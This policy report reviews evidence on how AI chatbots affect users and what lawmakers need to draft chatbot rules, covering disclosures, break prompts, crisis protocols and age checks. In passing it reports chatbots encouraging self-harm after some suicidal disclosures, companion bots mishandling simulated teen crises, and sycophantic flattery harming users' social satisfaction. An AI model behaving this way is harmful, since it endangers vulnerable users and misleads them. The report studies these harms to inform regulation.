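# Evidence about AI's effects on users: what policymakers need and how researchers can be asked to produce it

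## Who needs evidence about AI's effects on users, and what counts as evidence

A chatbot is an AI product that answers users in ordinary language. An early example, ELIZA, released in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by matching keywords to scripted replies (Congressional Research Service, *AI Chatbots as Companions*, 2026). Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to predict plausible replies, and people use them for homework, office work and personal problems. Companies market companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, for friendship, romance or emotional support. Many people use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in the same way. Evidence about effects on users covers what happens to all these people, such as whether they grow lonelier, sleep worse, learn more or come to harm.

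American states began passing laws on chatbots in 2025, and the pace rose sharply in 2026. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), found that by the end of July 2026 legislators in 34 states had introduced around 100 chatbot bills that year, and 16 had become law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) now counts nearly 126 bills in 37 states. California's governor signed new chatbot rules in September (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*), and New York's governor followed in October with a ban on a dozen "unsafe" features in companion chatbots for children (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*), bringing the number of laws to at least 18.

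JCOTS took the figure of 16 from an earlier edition of the same tracker, by Gluck and Fryc (2026), which lists 16 laws in 15 states because New York has two. Five of the 16 date from 2025, so the total for 2026 alone is at least 13. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found twelve states with companion chatbot laws at the start of September. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) had already counted fourteen states that enacted "companion-chatbot or similar laws" in 2026. Most of the difference probably comes from how each source defined a companion chatbot. Only three of the twelve laws that Tobey and colleagues examined were in force when they wrote. The other nine take effect in 2027, so hardly any of this legislation has had time to produce results that researchers could study.

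A law's definitions also determine which users it covers. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), enacted laws generally define a companion chatbot as one that simulates a continuing human relationship, remembers earlier conversations and keeps up a dialogue about the user's personal life. In several states, a chatbot must also ask personal questions unprompted to meet the definition, and most states exempt virtual assistants and customer service tools. But JCOTS cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that only 5% of people who use AI for emotional support used a product marketed for companionship. JCOTS concluded that the distinction between companion chatbots and other chatbots used for company is not meaningful for policy.

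Legislative staff acknowledge that the evidence is limited. The Congressional Research Service told Congress in August 2026 that much of what is known about AI's effects on users comes from short-term studies or company disclosures. JCOTS found little evidence to support causal claims about whole populations but still recommended legislation.

### Who uses the evidence, and when

Bill drafters need evidence about AI's effects on users earliest, when they decide which products to cover and which features to restrict. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies were trying to write state safety rules that would exempt some of their key products. Advocacy groups offer evidence such as the stories and chat logs that the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation, collects from people who suffered delusions while using chatbots.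 The project's founder, Etienne Brisson, considers such evidence the best way to compel regulation, according to Mills Rodrigo's *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (2026).

Once a bill reaches a committee, the committee's staff look for witnesses and briefings. A subcommittee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on the risks and benefits of chatbots in November 2025, and Eric Lin, a psychiatrist and researcher at Stanford, testified in favor of Washington State's chatbot disclosure bill. Research services take longer and consult more sources. The Congressional Research Service writes for Congress, and JCOTS writes for Virginia's General Assembly, which sent it two chatbot bills to study during the 2026 session. JCOTS reviewed the literature and interviewed interested parties, including Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Computer & Communications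 Industry Association, a trade group. One state legislature passed a law, the Curbing Harmful AI Technology Act (SB 1700), that commissions research on chatbot regulation and imposes no rules directly, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

Regulators, unlike everyone above, can compel answers. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to explain what they had done to evaluate the safety of companion chatbots. Courts usually get involved last and consider narrower questions. In a wrongful death suit the issue is whether one product contributed to one death, and an average over thousands of users does little to settle that. A consumer protection suit, such as the one that eight states brought against OpenAI in October 2026, depends heavily on what the company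 told its customers. A chat log that matters enormously to a court may therefore be of limited use to a drafter, who has to write a rule for millions of people.

### The kinds of evidence

A case report describes what happened to one person. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life. JCOTS notes that *The New York Times* has documented more than 50 cases of psychological crisis associated with chatbot use. Well-documented cases establish that such crises occur, and they often show the sequence of events in more detail than any other method can. They cannot establish how common the crises are or what the person would have done without the chatbot, and collecting more cases does not solve this problem. The Human Line Project has almost 450, and Brisson acknowledges their selection bias, since they come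 from people who chose to submit them, usually because something had gone badly wrong.

A survey puts the same questions to many people, and if the sample is representative, its results describe a population. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 64% of American teenagers use chatbots and 28% use them almost daily. Case reports can't provide such figures. But respondents describe their own behaviour, sometimes wrongly, and their answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children's media safety, found that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion, while in Pew's survey only 9% used Character.AI. The figures most likely differ because teenagers and researchers mean different things by "companion". In a British survey, 79% of teenage respondents had used an AI companion, and their favourite was ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot.

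Researchers can avoid relying on users' faulty memories by reading their conversations. Jared Moore, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, and his colleagues analysed more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who reported severe psychological harm after long chatbot use. They found that when a user disclosed suicidal thoughts, the replies discouraged self-harm 56.4% of the time. Chat records show the order of events and the exact words on both sides. But these 19 people came forward because of harm, so their records can't represent those of ordinary users. Chat records also don't show whether a user slept, called a friend or did something dangerous after closing the app, so researchers need another source for that.

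In a model evaluation, researchers write the user's side of the conversation and grade the model's replies, so no real user is involved. For one 2025 study that JCOTS describes, researchers simulated adolescents in crisis on 25 popular chatbots and found that companion chatbots handled the crises worse than general-purpose ones. Such tests are quick, they put every product in the same situation, and anyone can repeat them when a new model comes out. A bad reply is a good reason to worry about real teenagers, but the test measures only the product's behavior, not its effect on them. Moore ran tests like these before he became convinced that simulations were not enough and turned to chat logs.

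None of the four methods settles whether chatbots cause the harm, which is what legislators most want to know. Suppose a survey finds that the people who talk to chatbots most are also the loneliest. This correlation has several possible explanations. Lonely people may turn to chatbots because they have few others to talk to, heavy use may make people lonelier by replacing time with friends, or something else, such as illness or a move to a new city, may cause both. More than one of these can be true at once, and the survey result would be the same in every case. But the right law depends on the explanation. A daily time limit might help people whom heavy use has made lonely, but it might take a comfort away from people who were already lonely.

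A randomised trial separates these explanations by assigning people to conditions by chance. If a coin toss decides who gets the chatbot, the two groups should start out about equally lonely, and a difference at the end that is too large for luck can be attributed to the chatbot. JCOTS describes an experiment in which researchers recruited a representative sample of 3,000 people, assigned them to groups that talked to different chatbots, and found that flattering replies left people less satisfied with their real social lives. But trials are poor at detecting rare harms. Suppose a harm affects one user in 10,000 each year. A year-long trial with 3,000 participants would most likely record no cases. Yet ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by OpenAI's figures, as Mills Rodrigo reported in June 2026, and at that scale the same rate would mean about 90,000 people harmed a year. Ethics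 boards also limit what trials can test, and none would let researchers assign suicidal teenagers to a chatbot that they expect to make matters worse.

A longitudinal study follows the same people over months or years, so researchers can see which change came first and whether an effect lasts. JCOTS cites a study of chatbots built to treat mental health conditions in which symptoms of depression and anxiety had improved after two months, but the benefit was negligible by three months. If the study had ended at two months, it would have found only the improvement. Long studies are expensive, though, and participants drop out, often those who are struggling most. Unless researchers randomly assign who uses the chatbot, something else could also explain the changes they find.

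People drafting a law may care less about whether chatbots do harm than about whether a proposed safeguard works, which requires testing the safeguard itself. For example, every companion chatbot law that MultiState reviewed in mid-2026 requires reminding users that they are talking to a machine, but Mills Rodrigo reported in the same month that such disclosures were untested. A proper test would show the reminder to randomly chosen users and not to others, then compare how long they stayed and how they fared. It would need to check whether the reminder appeared on schedule and, separately, whether it changed anything. Even a clear result would hold only for that design in that product, because a notice every three hours may work quite differently from one every hour.

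Evidence synthesis means finding, grading and combining many studies on one question. The psychologist Amy Orben did this for teenagers and digital technology, drawing on more than 80 systematic reviews, meta-analyses (statistical poolings of several studies) and key studies. Orben found a small negative correlation between technology use and well-being, but much of the research was low quality and measured people only once. A synthesis protects a legislator from being swayed by a single striking study published just before a vote, but it cannot make weak studies strong. The evidence on chatbots is even more limited. For example, one 2026 review that the Congressional Research Service cites covers mass-media stories about psychiatric harm, so it depends on what journalists chose to report.

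### Why the evidence arrives late

Some of the delay arises because products change faster than studies finish. Regulatory theorists usually use the term "pacing problem" for law lagging behind technology, but JCOTS applies it to science as well. A chatbot in 2024 could behave very differently from the same chatbot in 2022, so a sound finding about the older version may not hold for the newer one. The SAFE BOTs Act, a bill in Congress, would have the federal health department study chatbots and minors' mental health for four years, about as long as ChatGPT has been on the market.

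The rest of the delay comes from information asymmetry. Companies have the conversations and their own test results, and they can change a feature for some users and observe the effects. Outside researchers have only what users choose to give them. Mills Rodrigo describes the Human Line Project's collection of almost 450 stories as the largest repository of such chat logs that a company isn't keeping hidden. The secrecy partly protects users, whose conversations are highly private, but it also protects the companies. In a 2025 article that JCOTS quotes, Orben and J. Nathan Matias accuse corporations in several fields of exploiting the difficulty of reaching scientific answers to put off accountability. The two problems also make each other worse, because a researcher who waits a year for records may be studying a product that is no longer available. Lin welcomed Washington's quick action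 as a chance to learn whether such measures work, but still wanted more data from the big model companies.

Lawmakers have to decide what to do in the meantime, and there are three competing positions. The first is that rules should go no further than sound evidence supports, since an untested rule may fail or cause harm. The second is that early, incomplete evidence is enough to justify safeguards now when the harm to some users is as serious as suicide. The third is that the law should first make the missing information available by requiring companies to report incidents, submit to audits and open their records to researchers.

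## What lawmakers must know to draft rules for chatbots

Most American chatbot bills contain some mix of the same provisions: reminders that the chatbot is not human, prompts to take a break, a procedure for users who mention suicide, limits on flattering or human-like design, age checks, and parental controls. The bills are similar partly because legislators copy from other states. JCOTS lists seven states, from Connecticut to Washington, whose legislators modelled proposals on California's SB 243. Each provision assumes something about how users behave, and the proposals modelled on SB 243 repeat any mistaken assumptions in it.

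### The main texts and their status

SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), became law in October 2025. New York had passed its companion chatbot law earlier that year in the state budget, and both states added rules in autumn 2026. Virginia's HB 635 and SB 796, the two bills JCOTS studied, are not law. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to ensure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for that duty.

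Congress has not enacted a chatbot law, but it is considering several bills. The GUARD Act (U.S. Senate, *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026*, 2026) would ban AI companions for people under 18. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, according to Senator Josh Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026), and sent it to the full Senate on May 11. The SAFE BOTs Act, a House bill, would require disclosures, break reminders and crisis procedures for minors. The KIDS Act, which combines 12 bills on children's online safety, includes much the same requirements. It passed the House 267 to 117 on June 29, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026).

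The Senate Commerce Committee approved a competing package in August, but lawmakers had reached no consensus by October 9, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). In mid-November, Mollenkamp's *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (2026) reported that senators hoped to pass child safety measures as part of the annual defence bill. The measure they had already added to the Senate's version concerns lawsuits over online sexual exploitation.

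### Which products to cover

A drafter can define a companion chatbot by its purpose, its capabilities or its behaviour. The CHAT Act, one of the federal bills that the Congressional Research Service compares, would cover software whose "primary purpose" is to simulate emotional interaction, friendship or therapy. ChatGPT would almost certainly fall outside that definition. California's SB 243 instead defines a companion chatbot by capability, as one that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". It exempts some smart speakers, video game characters and bots used only for tasks such as customer service. Read literally, the definition covers most general-purpose chatbots, although JCOTS notes a concern among analysts that the exemptions may exclude mainstream providers.

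Hawley's text for the GUARD Act defines AI companions by their behaviour. A chatbot qualifies if it simulates a continuing relationship or emotional interaction and, for example, takes part in exchanges where the user discloses emotions. A chatbot helping a student with algebra might therefore count as a companion once the student mentions a breakup. Civil liberties and privacy groups have called the bill's language overly broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

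Surveys of use support a broad legal definition of chatbots. About a third of respondents told the UK's AI Security Institute that they had used AI for emotional support in the past year. Only 5% of those users chose a product marketed for companionship, so a law limited to such products would reach fewer than 2% of all respondents. Pew likewise found that far more American teenagers use ChatGPT (59%) than Character.AI (9%). But these surveys don't measure harm, and companion products could still be more dangerous to each user.

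There is decent evidence that companion chatbots handle adolescent crises worse than general-purpose ones. In a 2025 study described by JCOTS, researchers tested 15 companion chatbots and 10 general-purpose ones with simulated adolescent crises that included suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. The general-purpose chatbots replied appropriately more than 80% of the time, and the companion chatbots 22.2% of the time. The general-purpose group recognised the need for clinical help in 90.0% of cases, against 40.0% for companions, and referred the user to a specific resource in 73.3%, against 11.1%. All ten general-purpose products had an explicit policy on self-harm content, but only 46.7% of the companions did. These percentages come from small numbers. If each chatbot faced three crises once, which would fit the figures, 22.2% means 10 conversations out of 45. Even so, gaps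 this wide are unlikely to be due to chance.

The narrow definition is still a problem because a product with a much lower failure rate can produce more failures if enough people use it. Take 100 teenagers, of whom 59 use ChatGPT and 9 use Character.AI, and suppose that each user brings one crisis to each product they use. At the average failure rates in the study, ChatGPT would give at most 12 poor replies and Character.AI about 7. The real numbers surely differ, because those averages don't describe these two products and teenagers don't take their crises to every chatbot equally.

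SB 796 would apply only to operators with at least 500,000 monthly users worldwide, which spares small firms the cost of compliance. JCOTS cites a study of more than 400 companion apps in the Apple and Google stores, many of which presumably fall below that threshold.

JCOTS found that many advocacy groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after legislators added exemptions and made other changes at the industry's request. JCOTS proposes covering all chatbots and letting a product earn an exemption through a risk assessment or built-in limits, such as having no memory of earlier conversations.

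### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

HB 635 would require a permanent on-screen notice and a pop-up every 30 minutes, and SB 796 would add another pop-up at login. Hawley's text would require every chatbot to identify itself as an AI system at the start of each conversation. New York's law also requires disclosure. SB 243 requires a notice for adults only if a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) points out that the law does not explain how to apply this test, and suggests that cautious companies give the notice anyway. An earlier draft, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, would have required the notice for everyone at the start of each interaction and every three hours after that.

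The obvious purpose of reminding users that a chatbot is not human is to correct a false belief, so drafters need to know how many users hold it. Data & Society, a research institute, spent more than a year talking to chatbot users, clinicians, developers and others about using chatbots for emotional support. In *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, Oduro (2026) compared this research with state bills. The participants generally knew that they were not talking to a human and found comfort in the conversations anyway. Oduro concludes that notices are not the most effective way to reduce isolation or harm. Interviews like these can't establish what share of all users are confused, and young children or people experiencing delusions may well differ from the participants.

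Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University argue that reminding users they are talking to a chatbot can itself carry risk. Their opinion paper appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they think it is a mistake to expect reminders to bring much benefit to people who knowingly seek out a chatbot to talk to, and they warn that reminders could worsen the distress of those who are already isolated. They also suspect that people may confide more when reminded that no human is listening, the Milwaukee radio station WUWM (2026) reported. What people confide to a chatbot would lack the legal protection it would have with a doctor or a lawyer. Both researchers accept that reminders may be useful in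 some contexts if companies word and time them carefully.

Both mechanisms are plausible, but an opinion paper can't show how often either one operates. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to find out how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best, according to Michigan State University (2026). A randomised trial of these untested reminders could compare a fixed label, a pop-up and no notice over several months, and measure distress, dependence and how much users disclose. Researchers should report results for isolated users separately, since an average could hide harm to them. The trial could also settle a disagreement about timing. Oduro wants notices about a chatbot's limitations and risks to appear during emotionally heavy exchanges, while Laestadius and Campos-Castillo caution against putting reminders inside the conversation.

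### Break prompts

SB 243 requires operators to give break reminders to users they know are minors at least every three hours during "continuing" interactions. The SAFE BOTs Act and the KIDS Act also use three hours. JCOTS recommends two hours, for users of all ages. Neither SB 243 nor JCOTS's recommendation gives a reason for its interval.

To decide when a prompt should appear, a drafter needs to know how long conversations last and at what point the risk rises. If few conversations last three hours, hardly anyone will see a three-hour prompt. A teenager who chats for 40 minutes five times a day spends three hours and twenty minutes with the chatbot but may never get a prompt, depending on what "continuing" means in the rule.

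JCOTS cites research suggesting that longer conversations make delusional spirals more likely and can cause a chatbot's safeguards to fail. This supports limiting long conversations, but it doesn't show that prompting users to stop would limit them, because users can dismiss the prompt and continue. *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) describes a stronger measure by Character.AI, a cap of two hours a day for users under 18 as the company phased out their open-ended chats. A trial could compare prompts at different intervals with a hard cap and with no intervention. It would have to measure sleep and total daily use, because a user who stops at a prompt may come back ten minutes later.

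### Crisis detection and referral

SB 243 bars a companion chatbot from engaging with users unless its operator has a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a service such as a hotline. New York requires "reasonable efforts" to detect and address such thoughts. SB 796 would also require operators to try to notify emergency services within 24 hours when a user shows signs of a mental health crisis.

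A crisis protocol works only if the chatbot recognises the crisis and the user then gets help. Recognition is easier to study, and the results for general-purpose chatbots in the simulated crises suggest that it is technically feasible. Real conversations may be harder. Moore and colleagues analysed the chat logs of 19 harmed users and found that chatbots facilitated or encouraged self-harm after almost 10% of disclosures of suicidal thoughts. JCOTS also cites a 2026 study in which models trained for mental health support handled crises significantly better than general-purpose models.

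Drafters also need to know the rate of false alarms, especially for a duty like the one in SB 796. Suppose one user in 1,000 is in crisis, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 900 people and wrongly flag 9,990, so only about one alarm in 12 would be real. Showing a hotline number unnecessarily does the user little harm, but an unnecessary police visit could be frightening or even dangerous. The same detector might therefore be accurate enough for California's rule but far too inaccurate for SB 796.

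Much less is known about what happens after a referral. From July 2027, operators covered by SB 243 must report how many referrals they made, but that number could rise because detection improved, the product gained users or more users were in distress. Researchers could follow consenting users after a referral and ask whether they contacted the service. They could also randomly vary the wording of the referral, or compare a phone number with a direct transfer to a human counsellor, while still offering help to everyone in crisis. A trial large enough to detect a change in suicides would be extremely difficult to run, so a drafter will probably have to settle for evidence that more people reach help.

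### Limits on flattery and human-like design

Oduro found that bills on AI companions typically don't restrict the design of chatbots for adults, apart from requiring suicide protocols. An early draft of California's law would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users of any age at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more engagement, but the final law omits this requirement. SB 796 would require operators to identify users who are becoming emotionally dependent and reduce the risks to them, while New York's October ban covers design features for children only. JCOTS recommends that the default version of every chatbot avoid simulated empathy and limit sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter users at the expense of accuracy. It also recommends requiring an account for more intimate versions.

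Drafters need to know whether a feature causes harm and whether an inspector can measure it. The 3,000-person trial that found social harm from flattering replies is fairly good evidence of harm, but it doesn't show how much flattery is too much. A law requiring chatbots to keep sycophancy "limited" would need a standard test and a pass mark, or companies and regulators will argue about every model.

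The same features can also help people. JCOTS notes that affirming replies may give users room for self-reflection, and that follow-up questions can help them learn to use a model well. A colder default might make a chatbot safer, or it might send lonely users to a less careful competitor. A company could test this by randomly assigning users to versions that differ in one feature, then tracking their well-being and how many leave. Outside researchers would need the company's cooperation, because only the company can change the product.

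### Age checks and bans for minors

SB 243's rules for minors apply only when the operator "knows" that the user is a minor, so a company that avoids finding out has fewer duties. Hawley's text would instead require companies to freeze every existing AI companion account on the day the law took effect, until its owner proved to be an adult, for example with government identification or a bank record. Typing in a birth date would not be enough. Companies would have to repeat the check periodically, and each violation could cost them up to $250,000. The KIDS Act does not explicitly require services to verify every user's age. But according to Roll Call, Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that its rules on users whom a service knows to be minors would push services towards age checks anyway.

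A drafter can also ban minors' use indirectly. California's legislature passed AB 1064, which prohibited offering a child any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. The governor vetoed it in October 2025 because it might amount to a ban on children's use of chatbots, according to DLA Piper (2025). HB 635 has a similar clause covering companion chatbots "capable of" encouraging self-harm, violence or drug use. Because a language model's replies are unpredictable, a developer could hardly prove that it is incapable of a harmful one. The drafter of such a clause should therefore probably consider what a full ban would do.

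Lawmakers need to know how many minors get past an age check, how many adults it wrongly blocks and, above all, what the excluded teenagers do instead. JCOTS warns that users can get around many age checks. A blocked 16-year-old might call a friend or might open ChatGPT, and the effect on their well-being depends on which. Lawmakers also need to know whether 18 is the right cutoff. JCOTS cites evidence that 13- and 14-year-olds trust chatbots more than older teenagers do, as well as documented harm to adults, whom a ban on minors would not protect.

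Researchers could study a ban by comparing people just under 18 with people just over 18. The two groups are nearly the same age, so a gap in well-being that appears after the ban starts would probably be due to the ban. The researchers would also need the same comparison from before the ban, because people often leave school or home at about 18.

### Parental controls

Birnbaum (2026) reports in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* that the KIDS Act would require parental controls for chatbots, and that the Senate's competing package would require "family accounts" through which parents manage their children's use. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) makes that objection to another federal bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Snap already offer controls, so researchers could study them now. Interviewees told JCOTS that some of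 these features do not work well for parents. Common Sense Media rates all of these companies' chatbots "high risk" or "unacceptable risk", but those ratings cover the whole product and do not measure how much the controls help.

Lawmakers still need to know how many parents use parental controls. If controls halve a harm but parents switch them on for only one teenager in ten, total harm falls by 5% at most, assuming all teenagers start with the same risk, and by less if the parents who use them are mostly those whose children were already safest. JCOTS therefore recommends that accounts for minors start with the strictest settings, which parents can loosen. A company could test this by randomly giving new teenage accounts strict or ordinary default settings, then comparing use, attempts to open a second account and well-being some months later.

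| Provision | Example | What the drafter needs to know | Evidence on the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders | HB 635: permanent notice and a pop-up every 30 minutes | How many users are mistaken, and how reminders affect isolated users | Oduro reports that participants mostly knew already; effects on well-being remain an open question |
| Break prompts | SB 243: every three hours for known minors | How long conversations last, and whether users stop | Longer conversations look riskier, which does not show that prompts shorten them |
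| Crisis protocols | SB 796: hotline message and attempt to notify emergency services | Missed crises, false alarms, and whether users get help | General-purpose chatbots did well in simulated crises; effect on users unclear |
| Design limits | JCOTS proposal: default model with limited sycophancy | Which features cause harm, and how to measure them | One large trial found a social cost of flattery; it did not test a legal limit |
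| Age checks and bans | GUARD Act: proof of adulthood for AI companions | Evasion, wrongly excluded adults, and where teenagers go instead | Users can get around many checks; effect on well-being unclear |
| Parental controls | KIDS Act: controls for chatbots | How many parents use them, and which ones | Some parents find existing controls hard to use; effect on harm unclear |

### The four numbers behind each rule

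To choose among these provisions, a drafter needs to know how common a harm is, how much of it the product causes, who is most at risk and how much the safeguard reduces it. Suppose a chatbot has a million teenage users and one in 1,000 suffers a certain harm each year, for a total of 1,000 cases. If the chatbot causes 20% of these cases, a perfect rule could prevent 200, and a safeguard that stops 30% of those would prevent 60. If the chatbot causes only 2%, the same safeguard would prevent six. If it causes 20% and half of those cases occur among the 50,000 heaviest users, applying the safeguard only to them would prevent 30, and the other 950,000 teenagers could use the chatbot as before.

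Studies seldom report more than one or two of these numbers. A survey by RAND and Harvard researchers found that 13.1% of young Americans, about 5.4 million people, had used generative AI for mental health advice. The share of them who come to harm could still be anywhere from a tiny fraction to a substantial minority. The trial of flattering chatbots estimated a causal effect on satisfaction with social life, which a drafter can't convert into a number of suicides or psychiatric emergencies. The simulated crises involved no users. Combining results from separate studies is risky because they may measure different harms, such as mild loneliness in one and hospital stays in another.

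State laws could help researchers estimate the fourth number. Many of them take effect in 2027 and their provisions differ, so researchers could compare changes in self-harm among teenagers in states with and without a given safeguard, if someone collects comparable figures before the laws take effect. The federal SAFE BOTs Act could make this harder because it would block states from passing laws on the same matters, whereas Hawley's GUARD text and the amended KIDS Act would let stricter state laws stand.

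## What research has found about effects on users, and what it cannot yet show

There are many surveys of who uses chatbots but fewer studies of how chatbots affect those people, although in 2026 several teams published trials lasting weeks and surveys that followed users for a year. Some teams found that chatbots relieved loneliness, and others found that chatbots worsened it. Much of this apparent contradiction comes from differences in what each team compared chatbot use with.

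### Surveys of use

About half of American adults use chatbots and a quarter use them almost daily, according to a 2026 Pew survey cited by JCOTS. Pew also found that 14% of adults use them for companionship or emotional support. Other researchers report higher figures. Stanford's policy brief *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, by Jared Moore and three colleagues, cites a representative survey of 2,000 American adults in which 24% had used a language model for mental health purposes. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 33% of 2,028 British adults surveyed had turned to AI for company, socialising or emotional support at least once in the previous year.

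These surveys asked different questions. Someone who once asked ChatGPT how to patch things up with a sister might count towards the British 33% but not towards Pew's 14%. Frequency probably matters more for policy, and the British figure falls to 8% for weekly use and 4% for daily use. Most of Kirk's co-authors work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and their results match the institute's "around a third" that JCOTS cites. The two figures probably come from the same survey, in which case they aren't separate evidence.

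Figures for teenagers vary even more. Common Sense Media's 72% covers every teenager who has ever used an AI companion. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the same survey as finding that more than half of American teenagers use one at least a few times a month. Narrower questions produce much smaller numbers that roughly agree. The RAND and Harvard figure for mental health advice was 13.1%, and *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) gives 12% as the share of American teenagers who turn to chatbots for personal support.

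Shares of people are also easy to confuse with shares of messages. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. That is compatible with a third of adults having sought emotional support, if most of them do so rarely. The American Psychological Association found that 35% of psychologists had patients who used a chatbot as an extra mental health professional, but this doesn't show what share of patients did so, because a psychologist with one such patient counts the same as one with forty.

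Some surveys also measure users' well-being. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) covers 1,131 users of Character.AI, 237 of whom shared their chats, and links using the chatbots for companionship to lower well-being. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports on what is apparently the same research, now in *Nature Human Behaviour*, and singles out people with few social ties who seek emotional support from the chatbot. The headline's "may worsen" overstates the evidence, because the survey questioned people only once and can't show whether the companionship use or the lower well-being came first.

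### What OpenAI has disclosed

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations that show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is about 1.2 million people a week. The Stanford brief's statement that more than a million users a week show suicidal intent is based on this estimate.

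A number that large is a good reason to test crisis protocols carefully, but it can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. Suppose 4% of people go through a suicidal period in a given year, and each period lasts two weeks. At any moment, about 0.15% of the population (4% × 2/52) would be in one. If these people used ChatGPT as much as everyone else and told it how they felt, OpenAI would find roughly the share it did, even if ChatGPT affected no one. It would find the same share if ChatGPT had pushed some users towards suicide and talked an equal number out of it. To tell these cases apart, OpenAI would need to know how similar people fare without the chatbot.

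The estimate also depends on how well OpenAI's software recognises such conversations. Because these conversations are rare, small errors can change the estimate a lot. If the software wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, those errors alone would account for two thirds of the 0.15%.

OpenAI researchers had already published a more detailed study with the MIT Media Lab, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). They ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for signs of loneliness, dependence and similar states. They compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, and very heavy use was associated with signs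 of dependence. An average over all users can therefore look reassuring even when the people lawmakers worry about are doing badly.

Phang and colleagues also received 4,076 replies to a survey, in which power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend. Respondents chose to answer a pop-up on the website, and many voice mode users never saw it because that mode had launched only on phones. As with the crisis figures, these results cannot separate ChatGPT's effects on heavy users from the reasons they used it heavily.

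### Trials of chatbot use

A randomised trial can establish cause, but only for the conditions it compares. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran the trial that accompanied the OpenAI study. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average and socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes, since no group went without a chatbot.

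News coverage focused on a different result, that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day finished the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, object that participants chose how long to talk, so this part of the study was not an experiment. Lonely people may have talked more. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day and even the heaviest user averaged under 28, which Ophir and colleagues consider too little to make somebody noticeably lonelier. They also say the effects were often too small to matter in practice.

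Ophir and colleagues make a weaker argument when they say the analysis should have used changes in loneliness instead of final scores. They imagine a heavy user called Jonny, who starts at the maximum score of 32 and improves to 22. Because 22 is still high, they fear that his heavy use would look harmful. But Fang and colleagues adjusted for starting scores. Their model would predict a final score of around 30 for someone who started at 32, so Jonny's 22 would count in the chatbot's favour. The main objection still holds, because a breakup in the second week could make a person lonelier and also send them to the chatbot, and adjusting for starting scores can't correct for that. Ophir and colleagues add that the trial doesn't show chatbots to be safe either.

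In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. Their longest study lasted a week, so the finding concerns relief soon after a conversation. De Freitas told Stanford Social Innovation Review that chatbots aimed at the loneliest groups, such as the elderly and young men, would need careful prompting and perhaps regulation.

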